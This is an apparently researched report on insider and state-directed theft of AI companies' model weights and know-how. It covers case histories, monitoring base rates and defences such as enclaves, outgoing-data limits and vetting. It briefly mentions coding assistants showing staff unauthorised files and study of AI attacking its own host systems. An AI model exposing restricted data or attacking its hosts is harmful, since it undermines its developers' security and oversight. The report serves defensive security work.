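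Most of the 766 breaches were probably not theft in the ordinary sense. Convenience was a motive in 60 per cent, financial gain in 33 per cent and espionage in 4 per cent. In a typical convenience case, an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. In the logs, this looks much like the first step of a theft.

Verizon recommends reviewing the activity of anyone with access to highly sensitive data who resigns or loses their job, and reports that this check has caught many breaches. It also found that source code was by far the most common type of data that employees put into outside AI tools without authorisation. An engineer at an AI company could leak training code to a competitor by pasting it into the competitor's chatbot to find a bug.

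Surveys paid for by security vendors give much more alarming figures. According to the Ponemon Institute's *2022 Cost of Insider Threats Global Report*, 67 per cent of companies had at least 21 insider incidents a year. Proofpoint, which sells security software, sponsored the study, according to ASIS International's *How Much Do Insider Threat Incidents Cost Companies?*

The survey's sample and definitions are bigger problems than its sponsor's interest. Reed (2023) explains that the researchers interviewed staff at 278 organisations, all of which had experienced at least one insider event, so the 67 per cent figure does not describe companies in general. The definition of an insider incident was also very broad. Negligence accounted for 56 per cent of incidents and stolen login details for another 18 per cent, so about a quarter involved a malicious insider. The survey's average annual cost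 of $15.4 million per organisation is therefore a poor guide to the cost of trade secret theft.

### Thefts that never enter the samples

| Collection | Size | Period | How a case got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 48 thefts | Cases gathered by 2011 | US prosecution and enough detail |
| Hanley and colleagues | 50 thefts | Cases gathered by 2011 | Public information and likely technical traces |
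| Software Engineering Institute | About 1,100 insiders | Cases gathered by 2019 | Public case that was not dismissed or settled out of court |
| Gardner and colleagues | More than 3,000 incidents | 2001 to 2021 | Conviction or a finding of civil liability |
| Verizon | More than 22,000 breaches, 766 by deliberate misuse | November 2024 to October 2025 | Detection, and data from a contributor |
| Ponemon Institute | 6,803 incidents at 278 organisations | 2022 report | Employer that had already had an incident |

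The CERT samples all draw on one growing database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A theft could reach that database only if the employer noticed it, someone took it to court, and the case became public. Hanley and colleagues cite a survey in which organisations had handled 72 per cent of insider events internally, without police or legal action. At most 28 per cent of known events could therefore have entered the database, and events that employers never discovered could not have entered it at all.

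Moore and colleagues warn that nobody can generalise from their 48 cases with any confidence. The selection of cases could distort even the finding about resignations, because companies look hardest at people who are leaving. If 24 of every 100 thefts happened around a departure, and companies detected 40 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of the rest, they would find about 10 thefts near a departure and 8 at other times. About 56 per cent of the detected thefts would then be near a departure, as in CERT's sample, although the true share was 24 per cent.

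These detection rates are invented, and the true share could be close to CERT's figure. Differences in detection could also explain why no system administrators appear among the thieves. Administrators may rarely steal intellectual property, or they may know how to avoid leaving a trace.

Selection also affects the share of thefts that benefit foreigners, which was a quarter in CERT's sample. Prosecutors may be more willing to pursue a case with a foreign beneficiary than one in which a salesman takes a customer list to a local competitor.

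### Why most alarms are false

Like the court cases from AI companies, these collections can't give a rate of theft. The rate matters a great deal when a company decides whom to monitor. Suppose that 4,000 people at an AI developer can read valuable information and that four of them steal some in a given year. The company's monitoring system flags 90 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

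On average, the system will flag 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 thieves and 0.01 × 3,996, or about 40, honest people. The chance that a flagged person is a thief is so 3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 40), or about 8 per cent. The system correctly clears 99 per cent of honest staff, but they outnumber thieves by so much that they still make up most of the people it flags. For half of the flagged people to be thieves, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.09 per cent.

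Now suppose that 400 of the 4,000 leave during the year, and that 56 per cent of the thefts happen around a departure, as in CERT's sample. The company could monitor only the leavers, or only the people who can reach the model weights. Assume that 50 people can reach the weights and that they steal at the same rate as everyone else.

| Whom the company monitors | People | Thieves per year | Thieves flagged | Honest people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a thief |
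|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with access | 4,000 | 4 | 3.6 | 40 | 8% |
| Leavers, around their departure | 400 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4 | 34% |
| People who can reach the weights | 50 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.5 | 8% |

Monitoring only departing employees makes each alarm about four times as likely to be right, because thieves are more common among them. But the company then catches two thieves a year instead of nearly four. It could make up some of the difference by checking a departing employee's activity over the past year or two rather than the past month.

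Monitoring only the people with access to the weights does not change the 8 per cent chance that an alarm is correct, because thieves are no more common among them than among other employees. But it reduces the number of alarms from 44 a year to about one every two years, so investigators could spend weeks on each. The company could also use a much more sensitive system, since wrongly flagging even 20 per cent of these people would produce only about ten false alarms a year. Monitoring only this group would not protect training know-how, which thousands of other employees can read.

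A careful second check also helps. If investigators examined the original 44 people and were as accurate as the monitoring system, they would flag about 3.2 thieves and 0.4 honest people. This assumes that the errors in the two checks are unrelated, which is optimistic. An employee who emails code home to work on it in the evening could look guilty both times. A thief with a good excuse may also pass the second check, as Ding did at Google.

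A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent a year would be very good in practice. Google's software records six million events a day, and a system that wrongly flagged one in a million of them would raise about six false alarms a day, or more than 2,000 a year.

### How far the findings apply to AI developers

The findings about access and timing probably apply best to training know-how. Like many of the thieves in CERT's samples, AI researchers are technical staff who work daily with valuable information they helped create. They can also take it to a competitor that would know how to use it. Hanley and colleagues found that thieves often believed they owned the code they had written, and an AI researcher could easily feel the same about a training method.

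The exact percentages are much less likely to carry over. More than half of the thefts that Hanley and colleagues studied took place in information technology and telecommunications, but information technology companies made up only 6.5 per cent of the victims in the larger collection that Gardner and colleagues describe. Many of the older cases involved CDs, whereas Ding used a personal cloud account. Researchers at AI companies may change jobs more often than the employees in these samples, which would make leavers a larger group and thieves a smaller proportion of them.

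CERT's studies are a poor guide to the theft of weights. The people best placed to copy a frontier model include the engineers who run its storage and computing systems, and none of the 48 thieves had used such privileges. Most of the thieves took information that would help them in a new job or business, but few employees could run a stolen frontier model themselves, so the buyer would probably be a well-funded company or a government. Such a buyer could offer far more than a better salary. The assumed rate of one thief per thousand people a year could therefore be far too high for the weights team in an ordinary year and far too low once such a buyer starts recruiting.

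## How state-directed collection differs from theft by employees acting for themselves

A government that wants a developer's secrets can recruit an employee, get its own person hired, or work from outside. An employee acting for himself already has access and looks for someone who will value what he takes. The company may not be able to tell from its logs which of the two it is facing, because both can begin with a person opening files he is allowed to open. The clearest differences are outside the company, in who asked for the material, who paid for it and where it went.

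No publicly known conviction shows a government recruiting someone at a frontier AI developer, so the best evidence comes from other industries.

### Xu Yanjun and GE Aviation

Xu Yanjun joined China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, in 2003 and became a deputy division director in a provincial bureau for science and technology intelligence. From 2013, he and his colleagues invited engineers from foreign aviation companies to give paid talks in China. *United States v. Xu* (2024), the Sixth Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, describes how he worked with specialists linked to state-owned aviation companies or a Nanjing university. The specialists met Xu before a visit to learn what technology he wanted, talked to the engineer, and afterwards judged what the information was worth and what to ask for next.

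In March 2017 a man who said he ran the university's international office used LinkedIn to contact a GE Aviation engineer who specialised in composite fan blades for jet engines. The engineer agreed to speak in May, while visiting family in China, and warned that he could not share GE's proprietary information. But he did not tell GE about the invitation, and before he left he downloaded five of its export-controlled training files to his own computer without permission. In China he met Xu, who called himself Qu Hui and posed as a director of a provincial science association. The engineer went home with $3,500 and an invitation to return.

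The FBI investigated the trip and interviewed the engineer that November. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. In January 2018 Xu asked for "system specification, design process" information. With GE's help, the engineer emailed him a two-page document with a warning about proprietary information, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer, and later asked him to bring the computer on a business trip to Europe.

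Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, when he came to collect information from the engineer. He was carrying $7,000 in envelopes, blank memory cards and a card reader. Someone remotely wiped one of the seized phones. Agents also recovered photographs of the engineer's family and of a handwritten page of questions about the fan blades.

A jury convicted Xu in November 2021 of conspiracy and attempt, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. The sentence depended partly on an intended loss of about $50 million, which GE never suffered. The judge reached that figure by assuming that a rival with GE's technology would have taken 1 per cent of GE's business for one year. Nobody had shown a comparable loss in Linwei Ding's case, where the sentencing guidelines recommended at most six months.

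According to the Justice Department, Xu and his colleagues also hacked or copied computers in visitors' hotel rooms while the visitors were at dinner. In 2013 he had an insider at a French engine maker's plant in China put malware on a colleague's computer to reach the company's network in France. He was also the handler of Ji Chaoqun, a student in Chicago who compiled background reports on possible recruits. Ji joined the US Army in 2016 and planned to obtain citizenship and a top-secret clearance.

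### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, who is now Saudi Arabia's crown prince. Binasaker's first request was a harmless one, that Twitter confirm the prince's account was genuine.

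In London in December, Binasaker gave Abouammo a luxury watch and discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. Binasaker later emailed Abouammo a file on the account. According to the appeal ruling reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), Abouammo then repeatedly opened the account in an internal tool that displayed users' email addresses, phone numbers and network addresses. In February 2015, Binasaker sent $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father.

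Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015. He later told the FBI that one reason was "mounting pressure" from his Saudi contacts. Binasaker paid him another $200,000 after he left. By then Binasaker had a second source inside the company, Ali Alzabarah, a colleague Abouammo had introduced to him. Alzabarah also began looking up @mujtahidd.

Late that year Twitter received a warning that Saudi operatives had groomed Alzabarah. When managers questioned him, he asked his contacts to help him flee, left the country the next day and resigned by email on the way, according to the complaint described in the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. He then went to work for the prince's foundation.

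The stolen data was about users, so trade secret law was of little use to prosecutors. They relied instead on section 951 of the criminal code, which punishes anyone who acts in the United States as a foreign government's agent without notifying the Attorney General. Prosecutors must prove that the person agreed to work under the direction or control of a foreign government or official, which section 1831 of the Economic Espionage Act does not require.

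A jury convicted Abouammo on six counts and acquitted him on five, and he was sentenced to 42 months in prison. Investigators never recovered his encrypted messages to Binasaker. The trial judge acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that he had passed the data on, but found a good deal of circumstantial evidence that he had. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors should have brought the charge of faking an invoice in Seattle, where he faked it, rather than in California. Internazionale's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction* (2026) reports that the ruling did not affect his conviction for acting as a foreign agent.

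### North Koreans hired under false identities

North Korea places its own people on companies' payrolls. A programmer in northern China, for example, applies for a remote job under an American's name, sometimes using a stand-in for the interview. The employer mails a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper keeps it running and connects it to a device that lets the programmer operate it from abroad. The salary goes through intermediaries to the North Korean agency that employs the programmer.

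According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, one such scheme used the identities of at least 80 Americans to place remote IT workers at more than 100 US companies from about 2021 to October 2024. It earned the North Korean government over $5 million. Someone in the scheme also took export-controlled military data from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. In 2026 a judge sentenced two American organisers to 108 and 92 months in prison.

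North Korea uses these IT workers mainly to raise money, and some steal only after earning their employer's trust. The Justice Department alleges that one man, hired by an Atlanta blockchain company around December 2020, waited until March 2022 to take cryptocurrency then worth about $740,000. WaterISAC's *North Korea IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) quotes the FBI as saying that others have held an employer's code for ransom after the company discovered them.

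The Record's *North Korea IT worker scheme expands outside US tech* reports that Okta, which sells identity-checking software, found a "marked" increase in North Korean applicants' attempts to get jobs at AI companies or in AI roles. One operative described in Okta's *The North Korean on your payroll* had hundreds of interviews and strongly favoured such jobs. This does not show that North Korea is after model weights, since AI jobs also pay well and Okta counted attempts to get hired rather than thefts. But a worker who took the job for the salary could copy training code if someone in Pyongyang later asked for it.

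### The two kinds of theft compared

| | Employee acting for himself | State-directed collection |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking | Chooses what to take, usually from his own area of work | Officers or specialists specify what they want and ask follow-up questions |
| Money | A better job, a start-up or a sale | Fees and gifts, sometimes small at first; North Korea has the victim pay a salary |
| Patience | Often acts shortly before leaving | Can spend months or years on one person |
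| Recruitment and coercion | Recruits himself, or a departing colleague does | Invitations and favours, then requests, sometimes pressure |
| Routes | Whatever his job lets him reach | Insiders, travellers' laptops, malware and false hires, sometimes together |
| Concealment | Often slight | Aliases, cover organisations, foreign bank accounts |
| Use of the material | In a new job or product, where the owner may notice it | By a government or its companies, often out of sight |
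| Deterrence | Risks his career, a lawsuit and prison | The government is out of reach; its recruits and helpers may not be |

Tasking probably makes the most difference to how much a company loses. An engineer who leaves with stolen files cannot go back for what is missing, whereas Xu's specialists could study a partial answer and send him back with a better question. His ministry could also look for the rest through another person or company.

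The payments in these cases were modest by the standards of the AI industry. An engineer like Xuechen Li, who allegedly sold about $7 million of xAI shares before he left the company, is unlikely to risk prison for a $3,500 speaking fee. A government might therefore have to offer far more, or rely on loyalty or fear. It can threaten relatives who live in its territory, which a rival company normally can't do. Xu may have collected the photographs of the GE engineer's family to prepare for such pressure, or simply as background on a recruit.

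Prison sentences deter the people a court can reach. Xu served less than seven years from his arrest. President Biden granted him and Ji clemency on 22 November 2024 in an exchange that brought home three Americans, according to Fox News' *Biden commutes nearly 1,500 sentences, pardons 39*. Alzabarah never stood trial. Americans who helped the North Korean scheme are in prison, but eight other defendants remained at large in April 2026. An intelligence officer can reasonably expect his government to protect him or bargain for him, but an engineer who sells him files has less reason to.

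These comparisons rest on operations that failed. The GE engineer was working for the FBI for most of his dealings with Xu, and Abouammo searched for @mujtahidd with a tool that kept records. More careful officers and recruits would leave fewer traces, so public cases probably understate how well governments collect information through insiders.

### How often prosecutors allege and prove a state's role

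Prosecutors seldom charge section 1831, the offence that requires an intended benefit to a foreign state. The legal treatise *Prosecutions Under the EEA* counts about 18 cases under that section and about 200 under section 1832, the ordinary theft offence, so section 1831 accounts for roughly 8 per cent of the total.

A 2021 study gives a much higher figure for China. According to Boing Boing's summary, *Chinese-Americans are more likely to be charged with espionage* (2021), nearly half of the people charged under the act since 1996 allegedly stole for the Chinese government, about 42 per cent for American businesses or individuals, and about 12 per cent for other countries. If nearly half had been stealing for a government, prosecutors would presumably have used section 1831 far more often. Many of the Chinese beneficiaries were probably companies, which the summary seems to have counted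 as the government.

The Justice Department said in August 2020 that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions, which are few, alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. It also found "at least some nexus to China", a much looser test, in around 60 per cent of trade secret cases.

Prosecutors prove the state's role less often than they allege it. They lost on this point against Ding and the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, and dropped their case against the Pangang Group. They proved it against Xu and the laser expert Ji Wang. These cases are too few and too varied to give a useful success rate. Counts of section 1831 cases also leave out the Twitter prosecution, which used other laws, and any theft for a state that prosecutors charged under section 1832 because that charge was easier to prove.

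Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, who has published research on espionage convictions, told MIT Technology Review that nobody knows how many people have committed or attempted economic espionage.

### The charge that investigators singled out people of Chinese origin

In *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018), the lawyer Andrew Kim studied prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to July 2015 and sorted defendants by name. Convicted defendants with Chinese names received an average sentence of 25 months, compared with 11 months for those with Western names. Nearly half of those with Western names received only probation, compared with 21 per cent of those with Chinese names. Prosecutors never proved espionage or any other serious crime against 21 per cent of the defendants with Chinese names.

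Kim later extended the research with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. The Committee of 100 (2021) concluded that one in three Asian Americans accused of espionage may have been falsely accused. An acquittal or a dropped charge does not establish innocence, but prosecutors choose which cases to bring, so a failure rate near a third would suggest that they had brought some on weak evidence. In one case, the government accused a Ms Chen of using a stolen password to download information about American dams for Chinese scientists, then dropped all the charges a week before her trial without explanation.

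Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* reports that share prices reacted much less to an alleged theft when the defendant was of Chinese descent. This may be because prosecutors charged these defendants over less harmful conduct, or because investors expected a Chinese buyer to need years to become a serious competitor. In *Commentary on Andrew Kim's White Paper*, Gorski and Toomey (2021) argue that Kim's study captures only part of the problem, because the government has charged many people of Asian descent under other laws.

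When the Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022, Matthew Olsen, the head of its national security division, conceded that the programme had fed a harmful perception of bias. But he said that genuine concerns about national security, not prejudice, had motivated the department's work.

The evidence against Xu supports part of this defence. The Sixth Circuit noted that he generally targeted people with connections to China. If recruiters choose people that way, even fair investigators will find more suspects of Chinese origin, along with more innocent people who once accepted an invitation to speak. But Xu's methods don't explain the cases that collapsed. The gap in average sentences could reflect bias, more serious charges or larger estimated losses.

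A company that watched its staff of Chinese origin more closely would have learned nothing about Abouammo.

### Talent programmes, state investors and volunteers

Some thefts fall between the two kinds because a state can encourage them without directing them. Chinese talent programmes, like the one in Shanghai for which Ding prepared an application, offer researchers abroad a salary, laboratory funding or start-up grants. Joining one is often lawful, but an applicant with a working industrial process is more attractive than one with general experience, and officials can accept the applicant without asking where the process came from.

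Xiaorong You, a chemical engineer, sought support from one of these programmes for a Chinese venture based on her former employers' secret drink-can coatings. A jury convicted her of stealing trade secrets. She argued on appeal that racist testimony had denied her a fair trial, but the Sixth Circuit (2023) upheld her convictions.

State investors make it even harder to tell state-directed collection from theft for personal gain. Suppose an engineer starts a company in Shenzhen and sells a fifth of it to a fund owned by the city. The fund's managers may want only a return, or they may know which American design they are paying for. The engineer can intend both to get rich and to help his country. In 2022 a jury convicted Xiaoqing Zheng, a GE Power engineer who had been an American citizen since 2004, of conspiring to steal turbine secrets while knowing or intending that China would benefit.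 He received 24 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage*.

The foreign beneficiary can be a civilian agency rather than a military or intelligence body. Xu Jiaqiang received a five-year prison sentence for stealing a former employer's source code to benefit China's National Health and Family Planning Commission, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced for Economic Espionage and Theft of a Trade Secret*.

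Volunteers approach a government themselves. A. Q. Khan had worked in the Dutch centrifuge industry for two years when he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister in 1974 offering his help. Someone like Khan begins as an employee acting on his own, and his theft becomes state-directed once officials reply with a list of what they need. His employer would probably notice no change. The public evidence against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged over the recorder at OpenAI, is consistent with his being a state's recruit, a volunteer or someone with no government in mind.

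### What follows for defence

Exit checks and lawsuits are suited to an employee who leaves for his own benefit. A company can review what he copied, demand it back and ask a court to bar him from certain work at his new employer. These measures depend on his leaving and on a court that can enforce its orders against him and his new employer. The GE engineer stayed in his job throughout his dealings with Xu, and a lawsuit would have had little effect on Alzabarah once he had landed in Saudi Arabia.

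Counter-intelligence means finding out who is trying to recruit a company's staff and stopping or misleading them. A company can do some of this itself by requiring employees to report foreign gifts and paid invitations. An employee who reports an odd approach gives the company early warning, and hiding a paid trip gives investigators a reason to look further. But neither GE nor Twitter could easily have discovered a hotel-room search in China or a bank account in Lebanon without a government's help.

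A specific warning also makes monitoring far more useful. In the earlier example of a developer with 4,000 staff, only about 8 per cent of the people the system flagged were thieves. Suppose the FBI warns the company that a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of the 50 people on a particular team. With the same error rates, the system would have a 90 per cent chance of flagging the recruit, and would flag an average of 0.01 × 49 = 0.49 honest colleagues. The chance that a flagged person is the recruit rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.49), or about 65 per cent. Even if the recruit's training cut his chance of being flagged to 30 per cent, 38 per cent of flags would be correct.

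The experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter governments from theft or sabotage first among their proposals for AI security, and the sharing of threat information and incident reports second. Putting deterrence first makes sense if prosecuting individual spies does little to discourage the governments that send them. Companies and the government both need to share information, and the FBI (2025) advises companies to build a relationship with its local office before anything goes wrong. How a company handles a warning also matters. Alzabarah fled overnight after Twitter questioned him, whereas GE's cooperation with the FBI led to the arrest of an intelligence officer.

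Limiting each employee to the information their work requires reduces what any one recruit can supply. Abouammo could look up a dissident's phone number although his job was to look after celebrities and officials. At an AI developer, such limits would force a government to recruit more people or wait for its recruit to change teams.

Guarding against false hires requires checks at the start of employment. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued with other governments, recommends stricter document checks and in-person interviews. It lists warning signs such as refusing to appear on video and asking to be paid in cryptocurrency. AI developers whose own researchers work in an office may be most exposed through their contractors' remote staff.

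Export licences do not directly stop either kind of theft. The GE training files and the defence contractor's data already required a licence to leave the country. Deemed-export rules would not have stopped Abouammo, who was an American citizen, or a North Korean whose papers identified him as one. A licence requirement can give prosecutors another offence to charge alongside theft, as Orrick's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force* (2023) explains. Now that model weights are off Commerce's control list, to add an export charge for stolen weights, prosecutors would have to show that a remaining restriction applied, such as the one on foreign military intelligence users. If they could prove that a foreign government was directing the thief, they could charge him under section 951 whether or not the weights were on any list.

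## Expert assessments and tests of insider-threat measures at AI companies

AI companies rarely get specific warnings about a thief, so they have to choose defences without knowing whom they must stop. In a 2024 RAND study meant to guide that choice, Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to attack a company's model weights, estimated which attackers could manage each one, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

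### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
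| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders and criminal groups share a level because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. An insider has less money and skill than a criminal group but already has access. An employee working for a foreign government has both access and that government's resources. A company at level 3 should therefore expect to stop someone like Linwei Ding, but not a well-supported recruit of an intelligence service. Even level 5 only describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

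In July 2026 RAND published a matching scale for know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The report raised the number of attacks to 44, mainly because people can pass on know-how by talking about it. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

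Twenty experts contributed to the new scale, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They rated how feasible each attack was and how well defences could counter it, and the researchers adjusted the levels where the two ratings did not match. The scale carefully summarises what experts believe would work, but nobody has checked it against a record of thefts prevented.

*AI Security Priorities* estimates that a developer could reach level 3 in about one year and level 4 in two to three, but that level 5 would take at least five years and need the government's help. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, hopes to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on what takes longest to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. If the five-year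 estimate is right, a company that started work when the task force was founded would reach level 5 in 2030 at the earliest, after the target date.

### Keeping people away from the weights

The simplest measure is to let fewer people reach the weights. RAND's benchmark for level 2 requires a company to keep weights only on servers. In *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights, the speaker said weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines. Any company where that remains true falls short of level 2. Removing access stops a curious or resentful employee who doesn't need the weights, but does nothing about the people who still need them.

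Two-person approval addresses that smaller group. When one authorised person asks to move or copy the weights, the system blocks the request until a second authorised person agrees. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works alone. Two-person approval stops an insider acting alone, or an outsider who has stolen one employee's login. Most of the thefts that Moore and colleagues studied involved only one insider, so a second approver could often have made a difference. The protection fails if the two people conspire, or if the approver agrees to every request without reading it. The draft standard therefore requires at least one of the two to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

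Thiergart and colleagues also propose putting the weights in an enclave, a small, isolated group of machines in a single building. Researchers outside the enclave would send the model requests and receive answers. Only tested, digitally signed software could run inside, and nobody could type in new code and run it, so an engineer with a valid login could no longer write a short program to read the weights file.

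Confidential computing protects weights while the model is running. The weights reach the chip encrypted, the chip decrypts them only inside itself, and it encrypts whatever it sends back to the rest of the machine. A cloud provider employee or an administrator who controls the server sees only encrypted data.

The chips on sale do not yet offer all of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and manufacturers do not promise that the protection will withstand an attack by someone with physical access. Developers cannot add the missing features themselves, so they have to persuade chipmakers to include them, years before the chips go on sale.

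### Limiting outgoing data

A company can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. This works because the weights file is far larger than a model's answers.

A model with one trillion parameters (weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 10^12 bytes, or one terabyte. The time needed to copy it is the file size divided by the connection speed.

| What leaves | At 100 megabytes a second | At 1 megabyte a second |
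|---|---|---|
| Weights (1 terabyte) | 10,000 seconds, or under three hours | 1,000,000 seconds, or over eleven days |
| Document (100 kilobytes) | A thousandth of a second | A tenth of a second |

At the slower speed, a thief would need the whole connection for more than eleven days. Nobody else would get an answer from the model during that time, so the company would have time and reason to investigate.

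Limits on outgoing data protect weights far better than know-how. A document of a hundred kilobytes, about 40 pages of plain text, is enough for a detailed training recipe and would be gone before anyone could react. To delay it for eleven days as well, the company would have to cut the connection to a tenth of a byte per second, or one character every ten seconds, which would make the model useless.

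The more people use a model at once, the higher a company must set its limit on outgoing data. If each user receives 100 bytes of text a second, 10,000 simultaneous users need 1 megabyte a second and a million need 100 megabytes. An unreleased model that only staff use is therefore much easier to protect this way than one with millions of customers.

Compression helps somewhat because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, ordinary language compresses much better than weights do. If a company compressed its answers to a quarter of their size, it could serve the million users at 25 megabytes a second, and copying the weights at that rate would take about 11 hours. The paper also describes a stricter design, in which the most capable model gives only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, and the weaker model writes the text that users see.

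Thiergart and colleagues want the limit built into hardware, so that it holds even if an intruder has taken over the software undetected. They acknowledge that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends such limits as a complement to a system that verifies the model's outputs.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary" limits of this kind. It expected the limits eventually to become low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected, but it did not give any speeds. It also reported that setting the limits had an unplanned benefit, because staff had to work out what data was leaving the company's systems and why.

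### Dividing up the know-how

A company cannot slow the transfer of a short document, so it has to limit who can read it. In the scheme by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a company at level 2 shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3, it sets up formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people and labelled files. At level 4, it separates the compartments cryptographically, so that even a system administrator in one compartment cannot read the files in another. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

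Separate code repositories are the most familiar form of compartmentalization. They limit what any one recruited insider can supply, but they don't prevent employees from stealing material their own team can access, and they do little to stop researchers from revealing too much in conversation.

OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, according to a Reuters investigation from November 2026 that The Indian Express published. Five people familiar with the company's practices said anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on two outside services, GitHub and Slack.

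OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain all of its code, the critical details of its models, or their weights.

The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI could have restricted access to its best methods and still left a lot of useful infrastructure code where thousands of people could read it. Outsiders can't tell how much, because OpenAI has not disclosed what the shared repository holds or how many people can open it. The researchers from Hacktron AI reached this repository from outside the company in July 2026.

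Dividing the files is not enough if an AI assistant can search all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may show employees material they are not authorized to see. According to a court filing described by Reuters, Abdulrahman Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Reuters also reports that a member of the Saudi royal family was often in touch with him and wanted to hire him for an AI start-up in Saudi Arabia. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character".

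### Monitoring, vetting and exits

Monitoring software compares employees' activity with their usual behaviour, or blocks them from sending labelled files to a private account or a memory stick. It works best against people who are careless or in a hurry. It also raises many false alarms when thieves are rare, so its value depends on the investigators who follow up. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would add compulsory holidays, because irregularities can surface while someone else is doing the job. They would also have the company plant false information, which can help trace a leak.

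Vetting is meant to keep risky people out of sensitive jobs. The draft level 5 standard sorts every position into five tiers. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and for the top two tiers the company also interviews the person and their references. Staff in the third tier and above must report foreign contacts, and those in the fourth and above must also notify the company of travel. The company repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest.

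Private vetting is most likely to stop an applicant with a false identity or an obvious conflict of interest. Thiergart and colleagues say it is "inherently limited" and may never be good enough for level 5 without government help. A company can ask an applicant about contacts with a foreign intelligence service, but it cannot look the applicant up in classified files.

Staff also need to recognise when a spy may be approaching them. OpenAI has told employees about a training scenario in which a spy, a stranger to the staff, repeatedly visits a San Francisco playground with a child and asks an OpenAI parent about work. Mint reports that employees at Anthropic and Google have had similar warnings. The experts who advised RAND on know-how considered careless talk and approaches to staff the most serious threat, and technical controls cannot prevent either.

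When an employee resigns, the company withdraws access, collects its devices, reviews recent activity and reminds the person what they may not disclose. These exit procedures are aimed at an employee leaving for a new job, and the review has to go back well beyond the last month to catch someone like Ding. The draft standard adds restrictions after employment for the top tier, but California does not enforce most bans on joining a competitor, which would limit what those restrictions could cover.

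### What experts ranked first

*AI Security Priorities* examines where new effort would be most useful. Its researchers interviewed senior figures in AI, security and government, then held a workshop at which 14 participants scored the proposals. Seven other experts judged how difficult each proposal would be. The importance score is the average rating. The cost-effectiveness score also accounts for the effort required and how much others are already doing.

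| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | Online hub of security resources |
| 2 | Sharing of threat information and incident reports | Specifications for top-level test attacks |
| 3 | Permissions for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Study of how AI could attack its own host systems |
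| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing of threat information and incident reports |
| 7 | Audits of AI companies and systems | Security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for weights | Analysis of AI's effects on society |
| 9 | Mathematical proof of security properties | Standard terminology |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | Government-style background checks |

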